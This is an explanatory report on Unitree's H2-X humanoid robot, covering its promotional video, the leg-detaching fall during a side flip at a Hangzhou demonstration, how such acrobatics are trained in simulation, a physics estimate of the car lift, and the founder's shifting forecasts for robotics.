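# Unitree's H2-X humanoid robot: the promotional video and the fall at its live demonstration

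## Unitree, the H2 robot and how its stunts are controlled

The H2-X is a full-size humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree Robotics. Unitree introduced it on Wednesday 21 October 2026 with a film of about a minute, in which the robot kicks in a car door, lifts the front of a car and stops an attacker. The next day, at a conference in Hangzhou, an H2-X failed to land a side flip (a sideways somersault), fell over and lost the lower part of a leg. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) dates the fall to Thursday 22 October. Many reports appeared only on the 24th and 25th, and some accounts misdate the fall.

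Whether the fall at the live demonstration contradicts the promotional video depends a good deal on how such a robot does a flip and how much of the performance it controls itself.

### The company

Wang Xingxing founded Unitree in Hangzhou in August 2016. The company first became known abroad for relatively cheap four-legged robots, according to Gulf News' *Humanoid-maker Unitree surges more than 500% on Shanghai debut*, and has since sold relatively cheap humanoids too. It released the full-size H1 in 2023 and the mid-sized G1 in 2024. *What does Unitree Robotics' IPO mean for the humanoid industry?* (Wessling, 2026) gives the G1's price as $13,500, so an ordinary university laboratory can afford a humanoid that walks and somersaults.

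The G1's own sales are hard to isolate. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that Unitree sold 5,632 humanoids of all models from 2023 to 2025. Unitree puts its 2025 deliveries at more than 5,500, so nearly all of them were delivered that year. Humanoids brought in about 868 million yuan in 2025, according to Unitree's prospectus, *招股说明书* (2026). The average was somewhat under 158,000 yuan (roughly $22,000) a robot, which suggests that the cheap G1 accounts for most sales. According to Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree soars on Shanghai market debut* (2026), Unitree became the first humanoid maker to list on China's domestic A-share market on 19 August 2026. It raised about 6.1 billion yuan.

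### The H2

Unitree launched the standard H2 in October 2025. Launch coverage in Robotics and Automation News (2025) and Unitree's product page list the same specifications. The robot is 182 cm tall and weighs about 70 kg with its battery. It has 31 degrees of freedom, or independent joint movements: six in each leg, seven in each arm, three in the waist and two in the head. Its frame is made of aluminium, titanium alloy and engineering plastic.

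Unitree lists a maximum torque, or turning force, of 360 newton-metres (N·m) for a leg joint and 120 N·m for an arm joint. For scale, 360 N·m is enough to hold up about 37 kg at the end of a horizontal bar one metre long. Unitree notes that the parameters may vary with configuration and use. Its page doesn't give the speed at which a joint can turn while delivering that torque, which matters a great deal in a somersault.

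Unitree does not publish a price. Its page directs buyers to the sales department. Heymanoid's *Unitree H2*, a third-party listing, gives a price of $29,900, and the reseller page American Satellite's *Unitree H2 Humanoid Robot (Coming Soon)* gives $39,900. Neither is good evidence of what a customer pays.

These figures are for the H2 and are only a guide to the H2-X, the robot that fell. Kim (2026) reported in *유니트리 H2-X 공개*, an article for South Korea's Electronic Times, that Unitree had disclosed no detailed hardware specifications for the H2-X at its launch apart from a running time of up to eight hours.

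### How a humanoid learns a flip

Engineers usually make a robot do a flip through motion tracking, rather than by programming each joint's movements. They train a controller, the software that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second, to reproduce a given movement while keeping the robot balanced. Unitree has not explained how it produced the H2-X's movements. The nearest thing to a public account of its methods is *OmniXtreme* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a joint laboratory of Unitree and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, co-authored by Wang Xingxing. The paper uses a different Unitree robot, the G1.

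Wang and colleagues started with movements from archives of motion capture, in which cameras or worn sensors record how a person's joints move, and from a library of ready-made animations. Software then fitted each movement to the robot's proportions. The result, called a reference, gives a target angle and speed for each joint at every instant. A robot that only replayed these angles would soon fall, because its weight, motors and feet differ from a human acrobat's.

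So the controller has to practise, and it does so in simulation, through reinforcement learning. A virtual robot attempts the movement over and over, a formula scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the controller towards whatever scored well. One of the terms in the score concerns the position of the torso:

$$r = 0.5\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert p_{\mathrm{err}}\rVert^{2}}{0.3^{2}}\right)$$

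Here $p_{\mathrm{err}}$ is the distance in metres between the torso and its reference position. A perfect match earns 0.5, an error of 10 cm about 0.45, and an error of 30 cm 0.18. Similar terms reward the right orientation, limb positions and speeds. Jerky commands, joints pushed past their limits and unwanted contacts reduce the reward. The simulator ends an attempt early if the torso, a hand or a foot is more than 25 cm too high or too low, or if the torso's orientation is wrong by more than 0.8 radians, about 46 degrees. Wang and colleagues trained one expert controller for each movement this way, then trained a single larger network to imitate all the experts.

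A controller trained in a simulation that never varies will often fail on a real floor. Roboticists call the difference between the two settings the simulation-to-reality gap, and the standard remedy is to vary the simulation. Wang and colleagues varied the grip between foot and ground by a factor of about five, shifted the robot's centre of mass by up to 5 cm, delayed its commands by several milliseconds and shoved it every one to three seconds. In the last stage of training, they widened some of these variations by half and added steps up to a centimetre high. Roboticists hope that a controller that works across these variations will also work on real robots and floors.

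Random variation does not help much if the simulated motors are stronger than any real motor could be. An electric motor delivers its full torque only at low speed. For the G1's knee, Wang and colleagues modelled 111 N·m of driving torque up to 14.5 radians per second (a little over two turns a second), falling linearly to zero at 22.7. The real robot's flips were unstable or inconsistent when they trained it without this limit, and became stable when they included it.

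When the robot lands, its knee motors act as brakes and feed power back into the electrical system, and a large surge can trigger the robot's protective cut-out. Wang and colleagues therefore deducted points whenever a knee had to absorb more than 150 watts. Flips worked without this penalty, but the movements they labelled acrobatics, which included handstands and strings of handsprings, did not.

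On the real robot the controller no longer learns; it runs. Fifty times a second it takes in the angles and speeds of the joints, the readings of an inertial sensor in the pelvis, which detects rotation and tilt, and the next piece of the reference. It then issues a fresh target angle for each joint. A simpler and faster loop turns those targets into torque:

$$\tau = k_p\,(q_{\mathrm{target}} - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

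The joint behaves like a spring with a damper. The further its angle $q$ lags behind the target, the harder the motor pulls, while the second term resists the motion more strongly as the joint's speed $\dot{q}$ rises. If the body tips too far in mid-flip, the inertial sensor detects it and the controller shifts its targets to compensate. The OmniXtreme controller uses no camera, so it gets no advance information about a slippery patch or an uneven mat. It can react only after a foot has touched the surface and the joints or the pelvis have moved unexpectedly.

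Wang and colleagues tested the method in 157 trials of 24 difficult movements on real G1s, and 143 trials (91.08%) succeeded. In the group they labelled flips, 53 of 55 succeeded (96.36%), but that rate is slightly flattering because the group includes a forward roll and a backward roll, which are much easier than anything airborne. The movement in the group closest to the H2-X's side flip is an aerial cartwheel, for which there is no separate rate. A trial counted as a success if nobody intervened and no safety system stopped the robot, so an untidy landing could pass. The G1 is also smaller than the H2 and has about a third of its peak leg torque, so the G1's success rate can't be assumed to apply to the H2.

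A rival group's test shows how much these stunts depend on preparation. In *Extreme-RGMT*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the released OmniXtreme controller in simulation on two sets of the same kinds of movements, including butterfly kicks and aerial cartwheels. It completed all the movements in the carefully cleaned set released with OmniXtreme, but only 36% of those in a set taken more or less straight from motion capture. Ma and colleagues' own controller completed 18% of the rougher set after general training and 91% after special training on difficult movements. They also found that the difficulty is concentrated in a few short stretches of each movement, above all when the robot adjusts its body in the air and recovers on landing, and that a small error there can quickly grow into a fall.

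### What "autonomous" can mean

A film of a robot doing a somersault does not show who chose the move. In the simplest arrangement, a person chose it, perhaps weeks earlier. The reference motion is stored in the robot, an operator starts it, and the controller balances the robot. The robot is then autonomous only in that it carries out the preset motion and corrects itself fifty times a second without anyone steering its limbs.

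Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, is similar to this. Ma and colleagues tried both on the same G1 with the same controller. When the robot followed stored flips and kicks, 18 of 20 trials succeeded. When it copied a person performing acrobatic movements live in a suit with inertial sensors, including a running side flip, 17 of 20 succeeded. The person supplied the reference motion in real time, but the robot still had to keep its own balance, so a teleoperated flip is not mere puppetry. An impressive flip also does not rule out that a person was performing the movement at the same time.

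Controlling a robot's movements is a separate problem from deciding what it should do. To protect somebody from a man with a knife without an operator, a robot would have to notice the man, understand what he is about to do, choose a response and judge how much force to use. Unitree makes the same distinction in its prospectus, comparing the software for movement and balance to a cerebellum and the software for perceiving, planning and deciding to a brain. Its products contain the cerebellum. For the brain, the company wrote in May 2026 that it had not yet put its general-purpose model into its robots on any significant scale and was testing it at pilot sites such as its own factory. Some of its robots, including the G1, do carry a language model, but that falls far short of the ability to judge a fight.

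Unitree put its early research money into the body and the cerebellum. It began to strengthen its work on the brain only in 2024, and concedes that the brain's share of spending stayed comparatively small through 2025. The company also uses the word "autonomous" loosely. In its prospectus, it describes a choreographed martial-arts show of early 2026, with 24 G1s and one H2, as running under fully autonomous group control. The term fairly describes robots that keep their balance and timing without a human at the joystick, but it does not mean that they chose their own moves.

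Unitree did not disclose how the robot was controlled in the H2-X film, and Free Press Journal's *'Please Use The Robot Safely & In A Friendly Manner'* (2026) noted that the action could have been autonomous, teleoperated or pre-programmed. In the Hangzhou side flip, the cerebellum was responsible for the landing, whoever or whatever gave the command. This is the part of the technology in which Unitree is strongest.

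### Stunts as a way of selling robots

Unitree has also chosen to show this strength to the public. In early 2024 an H1 did a standing backflip, which the company said was the first by an electrically driven humanoid of its size. In March 2025 Unitree released a film of a G1 doing a side flip from a standing start, with a caption saying that the stunt had caused no malfunction or damage. The caption made a claim about durability as well as agility, and it covered attempts that viewers could not see. Nineteen months later, the H2-X fell doing the same movement.

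Unitree introduced the H2 in a similar way. According to eWeek's *Unitree H2*, the robot danced, did kung fu and walked like a fashion model at its launch, under the title "Destiny Awakening", and Unitree described it as "born to serve everyone safely and friendly". A film of the H2 kicking followed in January 2026. On 18 August, the day before the company's shares began trading, TechNode's *Unitree says its new humanoid reaches 12.66 m/s and jumps 2 meters* (2026) covered another model, "Superman", whose selling points were its sprinting speed and two-metre standing jump.

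Unitree has decent reasons to advertise with acrobatics. A flip is hard to fake in front of a live audience, and it requires strong motors and fast control. University buyers, who make up a good part of Unitree's customers, also want a robot that survives rough experiments. But a backflip has no use in itself, and Unitree hardly pretended otherwise in its earlier films. With the H2-X, it tied the acrobatics to practical work, presenting the robot as a "Kung Fu Legend Guardian" for security and emergency rescue.

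## The launch video of 21 October: what it shows and what it leaves out

The launch video lasts 61 seconds, according to Wiedza o Chinach's *Unitree H2-X* (2026), a Polish report from the same evening. Unitree posted it on X, on YouTube and on its Chinese video channel. It has about eight scenes, averaging less than eight seconds each, and reporters described them differently. Some of the differences are trivial, but others affect whether a scene shows something remarkable or fairly ordinary.

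### Kicks, flips and a four-metre drop

Early in the film the robot attacks parked cars. In Kim's account, it dents a door with a kick and then strikes the bonnet with its elbow. Guancha's *刚发布一天，宇树机器人空翻表演甩断腿* (2026), a Chinese news report on the later fall, also describes kicks and elbow strikes, with visible dents in both door and bonnet. Wiedza o Chinach adds knee strikes. Landymore's *Unitree Unveils Fearsome Bodyguard Robot* (2026), an article for the technology site Futurism, says the robot dented the door with a punch, but a kick is better attested.

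Either way, the dent is weak evidence of unusual strength. The outer skin of a car door is usually less than a millimetre of steel, and a strong person can dent it with a boot. The panel also cushions the leg by giving way, so a viewer can learn little from the scene about how the leg would withstand hitting a hard floor.

The robot also gets over a car, but accounts differ on how. Kim writes that it jumps over and lands, while Landymore writes that it front-flips over cars. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *秀我中国｜会功夫的机器人来了*, a short item for the state news agency Xinhua, call the movement a forward roll, and Guancha also describes the robot as rolling across. The roll in the Chinese accounts is easier than a flip, because a robot rolling over a bonnet can rest its weight on the car halfway, whereas one flipping over has to throw its whole body higher than the roof or bonnet.

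Flying kicks and somersaults appear between these scenes. Eastmoney's *“功夫传奇”，最长续航8小时！宇树科技，上新* (2026), a reprint from the Shanghai Securities News, singles out the backflips. Neither Eastmoney nor Landymore mentions a side flip, the movement that failed in Hangzhou the next day.

The most demanding stunt is a jump from a platform about four metres up. Guancha and Eastmoney both report that the robot leaps, rolls to absorb the landing and gets back on its feet. The X account RoboHub, in a post that The Gilmer Mirror's *Unitree unveils H2-X robot* (2026) reproduces, adds that it lands on mats. These accounts describe something closer to a stunt performer's fall than a gymnast's dismount, with a soft surface and a roll that spreads the impact over time, though the forces are still considerable. Other reports omit the roll and the mats. Bianews, in *宇树机器人侧空翻表演甩断腿* (2026), says the robot somersaults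 off the platform and lands steadily, and Global Times, in its report on the fall at the live demonstration, says it performs a flip after the jump. A reader of either would probably picture the robot dropping four metres and landing on two feet.

The four-metre figure for the jump may be overstated. Kim describes the robot jumping from the top of a red container in a scrapyard at night, and a standard shipping container is only about 2.6 m high. If this is the same jump, either the container was raised, the robot stood on something on top of it, or the figure is too high.

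### The bodyguard and rescue scenes

In the rest of the film, the robot has someone to protect from an intruder. Free Press Journal describes the robot fighting off an intruder armed with a stick, while RoboHub says only that the two face off.

The accounts differ most on the next scene, in which a man with a knife threatens a woman. Free Press Journal says the robot disarms him, Guancha says it blocks his attack, Landymore says it scares him off, and Wiedza o Chinach says it simply stands up to him. To disarm someone, a robot must follow a fast-moving hand, catch it and overcome its grip without driving the blade into anyone. It could scare off an actor who has agreed to leave just by being large and standing in the right place. Because the four accounts differ on what the robot did, the scene is poor evidence that the H2-X can take a knife from anyone.

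Free Press Journal also says the robot pulls a pedestrian out of a car's path, while Guancha and Wiedza o Chinach say it pushes. Eastmoney's description, in which the robot throws itself at a dummy just before the car arrives, resolves most of this disagreement. The dummy is the size of a child, and the Chinese edition of Global Times, in *中国最新款机器人，把外国人看呆了！* (2026), also describes the robot knocking it to the ground. Landymore was unimpressed because the car is moving slowly and the robot sends the dummy flying onto the pavement, which could cause brain damage in real life.

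Some invented but reasonable numbers support him. If a 70 kg robot runs into a 20 kg child at 3 m/s and carries the child along, both then move at 70 × 3 / 90, or about 2.3 m/s. A car rolling at walking pace moves at about 1.4 m/s, so on these figures the robot would hit the child harder than the car would. Being knocked clear may still be the better outcome, because a car can also run a child over. But a rescuer that is largely metal and weighs as much as an adult has to control how it touches people, and in this scene the H2-X either could not do so or did not try.

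The car lift drew the most attention. A dummy is trapped under the front of a car, the robot raises the car, and, according to RoboHub, a person pulls the dummy out. Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X ‘Kung Fu Legend Guardian’* (2026) describes a lift with bare hands. The paper's Chinese edition pointed out that Unitree had labelled the scene 道具实拍，仅供参考 (roughly "really filmed, with props, for reference only") and had not disclosed whether the robot lifted the car by itself or had help from other equipment.

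By "props", Unitree may have meant only the dummies, which Free Press Journal notes are used in both rescues. The word could also cover the car. A film crew can make a car much lighter by removing its engine, and scrapyards often have cars without one.

### How much force the car lift would take

A rough calculation can show what an unaided lift would require. Assume that a small car weighs 1,300 kg, with 60% of its weight on the front wheels and 2.6 m between its axles, and that the robot grips it 0.8 m ahead of the front axle, at about the bumper. These figures are illustrative because the weight and condition of Unitree's car are unknown.

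When the front wheels leave the ground, the car pivots about its rear axle. The front wheels were carrying about 7,650 N, at 2.6 m from that pivot. The robot's upward force $F$ acts 3.4 m from it and has to replace them:

$$F = \frac{7650 \times 2.6}{3.4} \approx 5900\ \text{N}$$

That is the weight of about 600 kg, more than eight times the weight of a standard H2.

The robot has to carry this load through its knees. Suppose that each knee of the H2-X can exert 360 N·m, the maximum that Unitree lists for a leg joint of the H2. The robot's own weight adds about 690 N. The greatest distance at which the line of the load can pass the knee joints is then

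$$d = \frac{2 \times 360}{5900 + 690} \approx 0.11\ \text{m}$$

If the thigh and shin are each 0.45 m long, which is also an assumption, this limit corresponds to knees bent about 28 degrees from straight. Straightening them from there raises the hips by less than 3 cm, so the robot can lift the full load only a very short way. Its legs must already be nearly straight when the wheels leave the ground, and it could not stand up from a deep squat with the car.

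The arms have even less torque to spare. Each hand would carry nearly 3,000 N. At 120 N·m a joint, the arms could hold that only if the pull passed within about 4 cm of the elbows, so they would have to hang almost straight. The robot would probably have to hook rigid hands under the bumper rather than grip it with its fingers. Because the load is so much heavier than the robot, the robot would also need its feet almost directly below the bumper to avoid toppling forwards.

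Freeing a dummy may not require lifting the wheels off the ground, as assumed so far. As a car's body rises, its springs extend and the tyres still carry part of the weight, so the force needed starts near zero and increases. If the two front springs have a combined stiffness of 40 N per millimetre, a plausible value for a small car, the robot needs only about 1,500 N at the bumper to raise the body 5 cm at the front axle. It could hold that load with its knees bent to about a right angle.

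An unaided lift is therefore quite believable if the front tyres stayed on the ground. Guancha, Bianews and Free Press Journal report only that the front of the car rose, and Bianews calls it a brief exertion, which fits a motor working momentarily at its peak. Lifting the front wheels of a complete car off the ground would require torque close to the H2's published limit. Removing a 150 kg engine from above the front axle would reduce the force needed to do this by about 1,100 N. The H2-X may also have stronger joints than the H2. The scene doesn't show which explanation is right.

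The Chinese edition of Global Times described a robot lifting a car that would normally weigh several tonnes. That overstates the feat several times over, since an ordinary small car weighs well under two tonnes and the rear wheels carry much of the weight throughout.

### What Unitree claimed

Unitree's short post on X pitched the H2-X as a machine to "serve and guard" its owner, according to Free Press Journal. It gave a maximum endurance of about eight hours and asked people to use the robot "safely and in a friendly manner". Free Press Journal also reports that Unitree mentioned firefighting, in addition to security and rescue, but it takes this claim from Hi-Tech, a Ukrainian outlet, and none of the video's scenes involves a fire.

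Unitree opens the film with a note, quoted by Eastmoney, that the footage is all real and not sped up. If this is true, the film doesn't use computer animation or the familiar trick of speeding up footage to make a slow robot look quick. This matters for the acrobatics, where speed is most of the difficulty. The film could still have relied on props, cuts, an operator off camera or many failed attempts, and showing only the best take can make an unreliable robot look reliable.

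Free Press Journal reports that an on-screen caption specifies that the eight-hour endurance figure is for standing, and Landymore, Wiedza o Chinach and RoboHub all include the same condition. Global Times omitted it from its launch report and compared eight hours of "operating time" with three for the standard H2. The comparison is fair only if Unitree measured both figures in the same way, and Phoenix Tech's *宇树发布H2-X“功夫传奇”机器人，这次主打“守护”* (2026) points out that the company had not disclosed the test conditions.

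If the H2's three hours of battery life include walking, the H2-X might reach eight hours on the same battery by standing still, since that only requires average power draw to fall to three-eighths. RFID World's *宇树发布H2-X 功夫传奇* (2026), from a Chinese trade site, notes that manufacturers mostly measure maximum endurance at low load with the robot stationary, and that running time drops markedly when a robot jumps, fights or carries weight. The eight-hour figure is still of some use for a guard robot, since a night watchman spends most of a shift standing, but it doesn't show how long the robot could keep up the activity in the film.

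Guancha reports that Unitree also included a notice in the film advising people to keep at least two to three metres from the robot. The advice is sensible because a robot about 1.8 m tall can reach roughly that far when it topples over, and an outstretched leg reaches further than most people expect. Landymore recalls videos in which one of Unitree's smaller G1 robots kicked a small child in the chest and another hit a man in the nose.

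However, Unitree is advising owners to stay out of the space in which the H2-X is supposed to protect them. The woman facing the knife, the child in the road and whoever pulls the dummy from under the car all need the robot's help at less than two metres. The rescue scenes and the advice are compatible if the scenes show a plan for future robots, as Wiedza o Chinach interprets them, and the advice applies to the current one.

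After the fall, Bianews wrote that Unitree's publicity the day before had stressed resistance to falls and impacts (抗摔、抗冲击), and contrasted this sharply with the broken leg. It quotes no such statement from Unitree. Guancha, Free Press Journal and Wiedza o Chinach report the wording of Unitree's post or captions, and nothing in that wording mentions surviving falls. Bianews's phrase looks like a reporter's summary of what the film implies.

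The video shows the H2-X dropping four metres, rolling and getting up again, and Unitree wants viewers to conclude that the robot is tough. This implication is weaker than an explicit claim of durability, which Unitree made for the G1's side flip but seems not to have made for the H2-X.

Descriptions of the hardware also made the robot sound tough. In *В Китае показали робота-телохранителя H2-X*, for the Russian business site RB.RU, Monakhova reports that the robot has reinforced joints and is 182 cm tall. The standard H2 is that height, and the H2-X's joints may be reinforced, but Unitree had confirmed neither detail for the H2-X.

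### What Unitree did not disclose

Besides hardware details, Unitree left out the number of takes, how it controlled the robot, the price and any sale date. TechRadar's *Unitree reveals its H2-X bodyguard robot* described a general release as unlikely. Eastmoney gives the price of the standard H2 as 199,000 yuan, about $29,800 at the late October exchange rate, which supports the lower of the two dollar prices quoted by resellers and listing sites. The price of the H2-X cannot be inferred from this figure.

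The video's most important omission is how the robot was controlled, because none of the scenes requires it to understand what is happening. An actor playing an attacker can rehearse his approach until it fits a fixed sequence of blocks and kicks, and a dummy stays where the crew puts it. The driver of a slow car can time its arrival, or an operator can start the robot's dive at the right moment. For the car lift, the crew can mark where the robot should stand and how low it should reach. The robot could keep its balance throughout without recognising a knife, a car or a person.

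Phoenix Tech therefore warns that the rescue scenes do not show that the robot can carry out such rescues autonomously in a real environment. Sing Tao Daily's *宇樹科技發表H2-X人型機械人* (2026) attributes a similar view to unnamed industry experts. The objection would hold even if every movement in the film were genuine and shot in one take at normal speed, because the robot could perform those movements without identifying the person it was protecting.

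A lack of computing power is probably not what keeps such a robot from judging a threat. Phoenix Tech notes that Unitree's page for the standard H2 lists a chip capable of 2,070 trillion operations a second and support for various AI models.

Unitree was more cautious in its notice to investors than in the video. It issued the notice on the evening of 20 October, the day before the video came out, after its share price had risen sharply for three days. According to Eastmoney's summary, the company warned that the humanoid industry was still at an early stage of commercialisation and that the maturity of the technology was uncertain.

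### When should a guard robot step in?

Landymore asks whether the robot will know when to intervene without being told. A bodyguard needs that judgment, and better balance or stronger legs would not show that the robot has it.

Part of the difficulty is that attacks are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 encounters a guard robot watches is a real attack, and the robot recognises 99% of attacks but mistakes 1% of harmless encounters for attacks. Over 10,000 encounters, it would step in about once against an attacker and about 100 times against somebody harmless, such as a cook carrying a knife or a friend running up for a hug. To be right even half the times it stepped in, it could mistake no more than about one in 10,000 harmless encounters for an attack. These numbers are invented, but any guard that watches mostly peaceful people has the same problem.

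How much the mistakes matter depends on what the robot does. A false alarm causes some embarrassment if the robot steps between two people or calls for help, but it could put someone in hospital if the robot uses the kicks from the start of the film. A cautious designer would let the robot do the mild things readily and the violent things almost never. That would make it more useful as a guard, even though the film would be less exciting.

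The other option is for the robot to wait for an order. The owner then decides who is a threat, and the robot only has to follow the command and pick out the right person. But somebody with a knife at close range may not leave time for an order, and a robot that kicks people on command will also do so for an owner who is merely angry. Unitree has not said which option it intends for the H2-X.

According to Eastmoney, Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, told the 2026 World Robot Conference that robotics would have its "ChatGPT moment" when a robot in an unfamiliar place could complete about 80% of everyday tasks from spoken or written instructions alone. He said this was two to three years away in the ideal case, and perhaps five to ten. Even with instructions, a robot at that level would still fail at about one everyday task in five. The guardian in the video would have to work without instructions,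 and its mistakes could injure people.

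## The demonstration of 22 October: the fall and the detached leg

Unitree itself hosted the event at which the H2-X fell, the 2026 World Physical AI Conference and Unitree Partner Ecosystem Conference, according to 21st Century Business Herald's *宇树王兴兴* (2026). "Physical AI" is the industry's term for AI that controls machines in the real world.

An H2-X doing kung fu was an ordinary sight at the exhibition. GeekPark's *宇树10周年，王兴兴：我劝你相信AI* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report from the event, describes robots fighting in a ring, playing table tennis and spinning a diabolo, and robot dogs dressed as pandas and dinosaurs. Its reporter thought such machines were still used mainly to guide and entertain people.

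### The fall

According to Guancha, a white H2-X was performing a kung fu routine on black mats when it attempted a side flip. It could not steady itself on landing and fell to one side. A lower leg then came off at the joint and dropped onto the mat. Bianews describes the same sequence. TechWeb's *宇树H2-X人形机器人侧空翻表演时腿部脱落* (2026) adds that it was the right leg and that the mats were cushioned. None of these reports mentions an injury.

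The robot fell to the floor and lost part of a leg, according to the first sentence of the Global Times report. The paper's English headline understates this with "stumbles", which would suit a robot that missed a step and recovered. The Chinese headlines in Guancha and Bianews overstate it. Both say the robot 甩断腿, roughly "flung its leg off", as if the swing of the somersault had torn the leg away, but in both articles the robot falls first. Both articles also use a milder verb in the text, 脱落 (to come off), which leaves open whether a part snapped or a fastening came loose.

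The reports suggest that the joint failed when the body hit the mat, in which case the fall could explain the failure. If the joint failed earlier, when the foot struck the mat, the failure could explain the fall. Video can't quite settle which happened first. A phone typically records 30 frames a second, and a robot of this height usually takes more than half a second to topple, so a clip should contain at least 15 frames between the landing and the impact of the body. Those frames are enough to show when the lower leg separated, but they can't rule out that something inside the joint cracked on landing and held for another moment.

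### How good the evidence is

All four accounts depend on footage that spread on social media. Guancha and Bianews describe what the video shows, Global Times cites footage circulating online, and TechWeb attributes its description to several media reports. None of them claims to have had a reporter watching, so they are not four independent sightings, and their agreement shows only that the footage is easy to interpret.

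A forgery is possible but unlikely, because the fall took place at a busy public event and Unitree, which had been a listed company for two months, had a strong reason to expose a fake. Unitree has not confirmed which model fell, but reporters agree that it was the H2-X.

The evidence for sparks is much weaker. TechWeb writes that some reports described what looked like sparks at the knee during the fall, but it doesn't name those reports, and neither Guancha nor Bianews mentions sparks. A flash could come from a torn power cable, metal scraping on metal or stage lights reflecting off a white shell. Even a real spark would not show whether the joint failed before or after the robot lost its balance.

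Nobody has reported whether the robot that fell was the one in the launch video. If it was, it may already have kicked cars and dropped four metres during filming, and could have arrived with some damage. If it wasn't, the video and the fall are evidence about two different machines. A photo caption in Global Times lists the H2-X among the robots whose guidance functions Unitree was demonstrating at the conference, so the company may have brought more than one H2-X.

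It's also unclear how Unitree controlled the robot. An operator may have started a stored routine, as would be usual for a stage show, but no report confirms this. No report gives the number of rehearsals or of side flips that day either. The robot may have fallen in its only attempt or in one of thirty, and the footage can't show which, because people are far more likely to share a clip of a robot losing its leg than one of a clean landing.

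### Why the date varies

The fall happened on Thursday 22 October. Guancha gives that date, and Global Times, writing on Sunday 25 October, gives the day as Thursday. Bianews writes only "recently", but places the fall one day after Unitree's publicity for the H2-X and one day before a jump in the company's share price. Guancha dates that jump to 23 October, so the Bianews account also puts the fall on the 22nd.

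The later dates come from how the news spread. Bianews and Guancha published on the 24th and Global Times on the evening of the 25th. TechWeb's article begins "10月24日消息" (news of 24 October), a type of dateline common on Chinese technology sites, and then says that the accident happened "recently". When Sina republished the article on the 25th, it attached an AI-generated summary that kept the dateline but dropped "recently", so a reader could easily conclude that the robot fell on the 24th. The summary also repeats the claim of suspected sparks but omits that it came from other, unnamed reports.

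A report that dates the fall to 21 October has probably taken the date from the launch video, which most accounts describe alongside the fall. Time zones may also contribute, since it is still the 21st in New York until noon on the 22nd in Hangzhou.

The hour of the fall is unknown. Wang Xingxing gave the main speech that morning, according to Yicai's *王兴兴再谈“AI信仰”* (2026). Guancha and Global Times both write that he had "just" spoken about the difficulty of moving robots from demonstrations to practical use. "Just" may mean that the robot fell after the speech, or only that both happened on the same day.

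### What Wang said that day

Wang spent most of his 36-minute speech urging people to believe in AI and, by GeekPark's account, discussed Unitree's own products only at the beginning and end. He said that almost everyone, including himself, took AI too lightly. Securities Times' *宇树科技王兴兴* (2026) reports his view that models at the leading AI companies already more or less improve themselves, writing programs and collecting data with light human guidance. He argued that most people had not felt the effect, because a breakthrough takes five to ten years to reach everybody.

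Wang expected a breakthrough in robotics within one to three years. In the most striking demonstration he showed, a robot connected to OpenAI's GPT-6 washed a paintbrush, changed colours and placed stones accurately on a Go board, all without extra training. He considered planning and navigation "in a sense" solved.

Wang said the remaining problem was "alignment", by which he meant the match between a model and the robot it controls, rather than the AI safety sense of an AI's values. A sensor may place a cup two centimetres from its true position, so the model starts with wrong information. Or the arm may move nine centimetres when the model commands ten. Neither error matters much while a robot crosses a room, but either can ruin a task once the hand touches something. Yicai reports that Wang singled out what happens after physical contact as the unsolved part.

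Wang's own demonstration suggests that there has already been some progress on this problem. The lines on a Go board are a little over two centimetres apart, so a hand placing a stone has to be accurate to about a centimetre. But a stone is light, the board is flat, and Wang chose the example for a speech. Assembling a machine or helping somebody out of bed would be much harder.

### A forecast that moves

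Two months earlier, at the World Robot Conference, Wang had been much more cautious, saying that robotics' "ChatGPT moment" could take up to ten years. In the same speech, he conceded that Unitree's robots were less efficient than human workers and needed retraining for every new task (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from 'ChatGPT moment'*).

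Wang's August forecast was less optimistic than his earlier ones. At the same conference in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he had said a breakthrough would take five years at most. Huanqiu's *宇树科技CEO王兴兴* (2025) reports that he gave one to two years that December, using much the same test of an 80% success rate in unfamiliar places. His latest date for a breakthrough thus moved from 2030 to 2027, then to 2036 in August, and then to 2029 in the Hangzhou speech.

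His forecasts differed even within 22 October. Yicai's *王兴兴预测物理AI明年迎拐点* (2026) summarises an interview he gave the state broadcaster CCTV that day, in which he said next year if things went fast, perhaps the year after if they went slowly, and about five years at the latest. That outer limit is two years longer than the one in his speech. The forecasts are not fully comparable, because a "breakthrough" is vaguer than the 80% test, but the wording alone can't explain differences this large.

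New evidence may account for some of them. Guancha connects Wang's optimism with the release of GPT-6, and GeekPark reports that on 12 October, at an industrial fair in Shanghai, he said GPT-7 might solve the problem in 2027. GeekPark also suggests a commercial reason. Wang admits that Unitree can't realistically build the same models as the world's largest AI companies. If those companies supply the robots' AI, robot makers will compete to make reliable bodies cheaply and in huge numbers, which is Unitree's strength. Faster progress in AI would let Unitree profit from that strength sooner.

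Wang was also speaking to business partners, who are more likely to invest if they expect a breakthrough next year. Two days earlier, Unitree had warned its shareholders that the maturity of the technology was uncertain. Wang may well believe his forecasts, but within a year they have moved by nine years in one direction and seven in the other, so they are a poor guide to timing.

### Whether the fall bore out Wang's warning

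TechWeb claims that the accident confirmed what Wang had said that same day. It reports that he conceded an AI model may generate highly difficult commands that the robot cannot execute with 100% accuracy. Guancha reports him saying only that a model's ability to generate commands does not guarantee that a robot can carry them out accurately in real surroundings. Neither "highly difficult" nor "100%" appears in Guancha's report or in the Yicai and Securities Times reports of the speech. The Chinese term for "highly difficult", 高难度, is commonly used to describe acrobatics, and Bianews applies it to the stunts in the launch video. TechWeb's wording therefore makes Wang's remark about everyday tasks sound as if it were about acrobatics.

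Wang was describing a general model that controls a robot in an unfamiliar scene and selects its actions without training for that task. A stage flip is normally a different problem, because engineers choose the movement and train the controller on it beforehand. In August, Wang called this task-by-task retraining a weakness.

The tolerances also differ. In grasping and assembly, Wang's examples, an error of a few millimetres can determine whether the robot succeeds. A flip allows much larger errors in limb position, as the 25 cm margin in OmniXtreme's training suggests, but leaves little room for error in other respects, mainly the timing of the push-off and the tilt of the body on landing.

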